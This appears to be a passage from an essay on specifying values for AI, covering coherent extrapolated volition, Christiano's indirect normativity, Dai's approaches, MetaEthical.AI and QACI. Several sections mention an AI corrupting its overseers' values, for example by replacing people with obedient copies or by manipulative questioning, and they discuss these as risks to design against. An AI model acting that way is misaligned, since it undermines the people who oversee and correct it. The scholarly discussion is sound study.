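A trained language model is a finite program. For any input text, its weights (the billions of numbers adjusted in training) determine an exact probability for each possible next word. One could therefore object that a company with a plain-English constitution has still formalised its values, in a function that nobody has analysed. If the model also handles moral questions well, it seems to be a counterexample to the claim that nobody can codify morality.

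It does support Jackson, Pettit and Smith's point that whatever a finite mind can learn has a finite description, but that description can be far too long for anyone to write or check. A similar issue arose before language models, because nearly all philosophers agree that two actions can't differ morally without differing in some other way. So in principle there is an enormous list that matches every complete description of an action with a moral verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both particularists and their opponents generally refuse to count such a list as a set of moral principles, because it is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing. A model's weights have the same defects. McDowell can accept the weights for another reason too, since he allowed that a physical mechanism in the brain may explain why people continue a series as they do, and denied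 only that this mechanism is a rule they are following.

The weights also can't serve as a specification, because they determine what the model does, while a specification states what it should do. If we treated them as the specification, every answer the model gave would be correct by definition. OpenAI's five models were all trained to follow the same document, but they would give us five specifications that often conflict. Suppose a new version of a chatbot begins refusing to help students with essays about vaccines. We could calculate from its weights exactly how likely each refusal was, but we would need the English text and our own judgement to decide whether the refusals were mistakes.

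## Can the philosophy be postponed or left to the AI?

A team that can't wait for the philosophers could build the technology first and choose its values afterwards. By then the philosophers may have made progress, or the AI may be able to do the philosophy itself. Several people have worked out versions of this plan, and two projects have tried to write such an AI's goal in full.

### Loading the values later

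Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people load any system of values later. Some who accept this thesis also assume that the philosophical questions can wait. Gabriel doubts the thesis, partly because the usual ways of building agents suit some moral theories better than others. For example, utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much happiness as possible, has nearly the same structure as training an agent to maximise reward.

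Rights fit less well with a system of rewards. Suppose a chatbot earns 1 point for each person it helps and loses 50 for revealing a patient's secret. It will reveal the secret whenever doing so helps more than 50 people, but rights are supposed to hold even when violating them would bring small gains to many others. Engineers can impose a constraint instead of a penalty, but Gabriel points out that they must then specify it fully in advance, and that trained agents tend to respect constraints only approximately. Theories that require only that everyone has enough are also awkward for an agent that maximises, although MIRI researchers had proposed "quantilizers", which could be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. Kantian ethics requires an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it hypothetically. Most systems in 2020 couldn't do this, but language models now discuss reasons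 with ease, so this obstacle looks smaller.

Gabriel concluded only that methods may influence which values people can encode. The later theorems about Markov rewards confirmed part of this. But a company that trains a language model on a written constitution can rewrite the text and train again, which is closer to the simple thesis.

Gabriel argues that engineers cannot avoid moral choices by letting an AI learn values from people. If the AI imitates a moral expert, someone has to choose the expert. If it infers values from records of what millions of people do, someone has to decide whose behaviour to include. Suppose a hospital trains a triage system on its nurses' past decisions. If the nurses took some patients' pain less seriously than others', the system will learn to give those patients' pain less weight. To correct it, the hospital has to know which decisions were wrong, and it can't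 learn that from the records alone.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, add that possible targets of alignment differ in how cheap and reliable the relevant data are. A user can rate a chatbot's reply in a second, but it may take years to find out whether the advice improved her life. A training method that needs a million ratings may therefore be useless to a team that later decides to aim at well-being.

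Gabriel keeps the simple thesis as an aim for designers, who can try to build systems compatible with a wide range of values. They would have to do this deliberately, and to check whether they had succeeded, they would need at least a list of the values people might want to load. Compiling that list takes some philosophy, though much less than choosing which values to load.

### What people would want if they knew more

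A team could specify a procedure for finding the right values instead of stating them. Nick Bostrom called this "indirect normativity". One way, according to the reference entry *Indirect normativity*, is to refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's "volition". Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on the volition of humankind, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish to be, and had developed further together.

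The most ambitious of these conditions is that we be closer to the people we wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing, and the decision would horrify him if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

He also wanted the AI to notice when a volition is unreliable. A volition may be unpredictable, too remote from the person's present views for him to understand, or self-contradictory, as when someone wants a banana only while he doesn't have one. In such cases the AI should be much slower to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if the people we would become would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp now, that may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's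 life with them. If the uncertainty is too great, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

The proposal postpones most questions about what is good, but it raises others about how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky called the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition "something complicated". He noted that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, since someone could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. He also suggested that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused preference of 60%. Someone would have to write the formula for weighing these preferences, which is the same problem as Ana's utility scale, but with billions of people instead of two.

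In the same essay, Yudkowsky warned against spending time on these questions. He found arguments about what a friendly AI should want "easy, fun, and distracting", and compared them to planning a victory party before anyone had a chance of winning. He thought the hardest problem was to design any stable goal that doesn't lead to disaster. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until someone solved this problem, the designers' intentions would make no difference. But he also wrote that a project can fail just as easily at the last step, by having nothing good for the AI to do. His warning is about what to work on first, and he gave no reason to think that the technical work would leave the philosophy unchanged.

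### A definition nobody can calculate

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences, though not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it in two steps. We make a mathematical model of one person's brain, and we specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function U is whatever the brain comes up with. This is like defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is an exact definition of a number nobody can work out.

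The AI doesn't need to calculate U to act on it, just as we can be sure n is large without counting primes. Christiano argued that the AI could form reasonable beliefs about U, for example that torturing people would score badly. In the LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader tested this with a small change to the definition. Christiano's definition searches for a model of the brain that explains a set of brain scans. Suppose we give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the scans, and the definition begins with a search for the data that produce this hash. The new definition picks out the same person and the same U. But an AI that can't reverse the hash learns nothing about torture from the definition alone. It would have to learn about people in some other way, such as by watching or asking them, as Christiano hoped it would. So the definition of a goal can be completely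 precise and still, on its own, give an AI no practical guidance.

Other readers worried that the person in the model, shut away for a hundred years to answer a moral question, might become resentful or spend the time with an attractive simulated companion. Christiano answered that the person would have unlimited computing power and could create a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues. He conceded that a person who realised she was in a hypothetical situation might change her mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. One reader suggested discussing the idea informally first, to make sure it was worth formalising. The advice is sensible, but nobody could have raised the objection about the hash without a precise definition.

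Christiano later preferred real deliberation to hypothetical deliberation. In this version, the AI keeps people safe while they work out what they want, and they eventually score what it did. To prevent the AI from corrupting them along the way, they also score, at short intervals, how much of what they value they have kept in becoming who they now are. The AI's utility is the product of all these scores. If it replaces a person with an obedient copy, the score for that interval is zero, which makes the product zero however highly the copy rates the AI.

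Because the losses are multiplied together, the definition of a loss is very important. If a person loses 0.01% each hour, less than 0.02% remains after ten years. People change a good deal in an ordinary decade, so somebody has to say which changes count as growth rather than loss. Christiano expected most of the losses to be exceptionally small, and acknowledged that this way of combining the numbers has many problems.

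### Dai's three approaches

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, the computer engineer Wei Dai described three ways the builders of an extremely powerful AI could handle unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve all the problems in advance and program the answers into the AI, which he called "normative AI". They could have the AI consult human philosophers as a "black box", without the builders understanding what the philosophers do. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, the "white-box" approach.

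Normative AI is strict separation on the largest possible scale. Dai objects that philosophers have made slow progress over centuries, and that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will ever meet. They can foresee some, such as those raised by agents that can copy themselves, but they cannot know which ones they have missed.

The black-box approach, such as Christiano's proposal, avoids this because the philosophers can deal with new problems as they arise. Dai thought the proposal hard to test, since the AI might need superhuman power before it could work out what the philosophers would conclude, and it might cause a disaster in the meantime. One commenter replied that people could test the two parts separately, by checking that the AI obeys simple boxes whose contents they understand, and by studying simulated human brains with ordinary methods once such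 simulations exist. Dai doubted that accurate brain simulations would arrive before powerful AI.

Dai thought the white-box approach might be the most promising, if only because so few people had tried it that nobody could say it was superhumanly difficult. But he saw no clear way to begin, and he preferred to make people more intelligent first.

The discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) considered another option, in which people do the philosophy with help from obedient AI systems. The AI researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about this option. Shah argued that if the overseers care about getting the philosophy right and tell the AI so, it should take care not to corrupt their values. Dai answered that an AI in a fast-moving world has to ask its overseers many questions, and these might corrupt the overseers' values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold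 back dangerous questions until people, with its help, had a theory of how values get corrupted.

They also disagreed about whether AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. Dai expected AI to help little with the nature of philosophy if people had made little progress on it themselves. Shah replied that philosophy may well advance more slowly than technology, as it already does, but that what matters is whether AI widens the gap. He thought AI might even narrow it, because people are only just capable of philosophy and so may have left more room for improvement in it, though he called this intuition fragile.

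Another participant asked how much philosophy a good future requires, since avoiding disaster and leaving people free to live happily may take far less than making the best possible use of the universe. Dai agreed that we might be lucky, but didn't want to rely on it. A plan by Mark Xu, quoted in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, would put off the confusing questions to a "long reflection" and use AI in the meantime to keep as many options open as possible. The plan still requires some philosophy, because people have to recognise which decisions would close an option.

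People may also need some philosophy to build the AI in the first place. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, was not convinced that people must work out the theory of rational choice themselves rather than leave it to an AI. But he thought the best reason for studying the theory now was that it might explain how the parts of a system combine to make the system pursue a goal.

### A theory of ethics as a program

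June Ku's MetaEthical.AI comes close to a white-box approach to ethics. Ku wrote a complete ethical goal for an AI as a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The program requires unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

For each brain, the program looks for the best description of the person as someone who decides based on beliefs and preferences. The description must match the causal structure of the brain, summarise the person's behaviour compactly, and interpret her charitably. The program then works out what her beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest mental symbols refer to her own sensations, and the program builds the meanings of the others from these using logic and causation, so that a symbol might mean "whatever causes these sensations". Next it considers how her values would develop in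 response to every possible series of inputs. It gives the most weight to developments that best satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value. Finally, it finds a compromise among everyone's values.

Ku reported that early on, components that looked easy to define often turned out to need more philosophical progress. Over time, Ku found fewer of these problems and more technical gaps, and eventually found no technical gaps either. Automated tests then revealed more bugs, most of them minor. About 42% of the procedures had a test at that point, mainly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

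This is one person's account of one project, but it fits joint development well in the early stages and loose separation in the later ones. It also shows why a programmer's confidence is limited evidence that the analysis is complete. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader noticed that Ku's compromise only ranked outcomes from best to worst. A ranking doesn't determine whether the AI should choose the middle outcome or toss a coin between the best and the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to have people's preferences range over lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done.

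The reader also pointed out that the compromise depends on how finely the program divides up outcomes. Suppose we measure disagreement between two people by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite ways. Ana prefers a park to either of two identical car parks, and Ben prefers either car park to the park, so they disagree about two pairs. If the program treats the two car parks as a single outcome, Ana and Ben disagree about only one pair, and the compromise may change even though their wishes haven't changed.

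Tests can show that the code does what Ku meant, but not that Ku's theory of ethics is correct. One reader preferred Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about the nature of morality. Ku replied that simulating a whole person copies her biases along with her moral reasoning, and that it is better to understand the reasoning and extrapolate only that. Another reader asked whether a brain contains enough information to determine what its owner wants. A thermostat opens and closes a switch, but we can't tell whether its goal is to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku thought that people, unlike thermostats, can refer to things outside themselves by reasoning about what causes their sensations. These are old disputes in the philosophy of mind, and anyone who runs the program accepts Ku's answers to them.

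### Monday's question and Friday's answer

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the research group Orthogonal also tried to write a complete formal goal, called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Leake gives the reasons for it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Leake and Persson present the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, with what they believed were most of the critical details.

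Suppose a researcher, Rosa, opens a file containing a question on Monday and saves her answer in another file on Friday. The formal goal refers to what Friday's file would have contained if Monday's had contained a different question, such as what an AI should aim at. The definition only has to identify these two pieces of data and specify what it means to replace one of them, so nobody has to define goodness or even describe Rosa's brain.

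*A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that "carves" a world into a piece of data and everything else. The plan also has to find the corresponding data in other possible worlds and replace it with new data. Most carvings will produce garbage in other worlds, so the plan relies on enough of them working for the right answer to stand out. Two carvings may also find Monday's question in different places in the actual world, one in the file that Rosa opens and the other in a backup that nobody reads. Replacing the backup wouldn't change Friday's answer, so the mathematics must favour the file that affects Rosa. This brings back the question of how a symbol comes to refer to one thing rather than another.

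Supporters of purely mathematical goals argue that such goals contain no human concepts whose meaning might change when the AI revises its world model. According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, this makes QACI easier than the problem of the diamond-making AI, because files that causally relate to a person are easier to identify than diamonds. However, the person gains the power to determine the AI's values, so if that person wanted diamonds, the AI would maximise diamonds.

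QACI and MetaEthical.AI postpone different parts of the philosophy. Ku had to take a position on what values are, while Leake and Persson leave this to Rosa. But someone still has to decide whether a week is long enough, whether Rosa is the right person to ask, and exactly what to ask her. We can't tell whether either definition works, since nobody can run one on the scale it was written for.

### Can an AI do philosophy?

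*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. It offers three reasons for optimism. Philosophy mostly needs no experiments, so progress could be fast. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, yet they have some, so developers who deliberately aim for it should be able to do better. Advanced AIs could also help find good methods. The main difficulty is that nobody can check the answers.

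The essay proposes a step-by-step approach to this. People often recognise good philosophy that they couldn't have written, so human philosophers could train AIs somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, which could train better ones, and so on. They would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. The essay acknowledges that this may not lead to the truth, because a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well. When such ideas were discussed on a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The discussion also covered the danger that people will reject conclusions because they seem strange and settle for something mediocre. For example, a panel grading moral reasoning in 1700 might well have marked down an argument for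 votes for women.

The essay also describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, in which developers would build several very capable AIs with different habits of reasoning. Some might rely more on intuition, others on simplicity. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. This could eliminate sloppy reasoners. But suppose two AIs do equally well on the tests, and one thinks that the suffering of fish matters while the other doesn't. Their scores can't show which one to trust about ethics. The essay makes a similar point, that a correct moral view may require the right intuitions as well as good reasoning.

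Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, based on impression rather than measurement. The essay recommends building tests of philosophical ability, but the graders would have to tell good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good. Training on people's approval may make this harder, since it rewards persuasive arguments whether or not they are sound.

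### Cheap proofs and scarce definitions

In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Their mathematical abilities have advanced quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. All of these proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

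James Tillman (2026), in the Forethought essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests why philosophy may not keep pace. Some models now keep improving their results on a problem when they use far more computing power on it than they used on any problem in training. Tillman thinks this probably works best where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in mathematics. It may extend to other subjects as models get better at detecting fine differences in quality. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but there is no comparable way to check whether a definition of benefit has improved.

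Quick formal work does weaken one argument for finishing the philosophy first. MIRI's critic in 2014 feared that mathematicians would waste their effort on ideas that didn't work. If an AI can formalise a rough idea in an afternoon and look for contradictions overnight, a team loses little time by trying a bad one and could explore many more alternatives. Given a list of ten requirements for fairness, for example, software could search all 1,023 combinations of one or more for contradictions. With such tools, Bar-Hillel and Carnap might have discovered within a day that "amount of information" was ambiguous. This speed makes joint development more attractive, because the team can test its concepts while they are still easy to change.

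The team would then have many more decisions to make. Suppose a program had searched in 2001 for cases where Halpern and Pearl's first definition of causation disagreed with the "but for" test. It could have found both the case of Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle, and the case of Ann, who loaded a gun that nobody fired. The two disagreements look alike formally, so someone would have had to judge that the new definition was right about Suzy and wrong about Ann.

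A language model could probably make those two judgements correctly, because most people agree about them. People agree less about whether leaving evolution out of a science course is a kind of dishonesty, or how much benefit to give up for safety. An AI can answer these questions too, perhaps better than its makers would. But its makers need a reason to trust its judgement before they build its answers into a definition, and Lean can check only what follows from the definition they choose.
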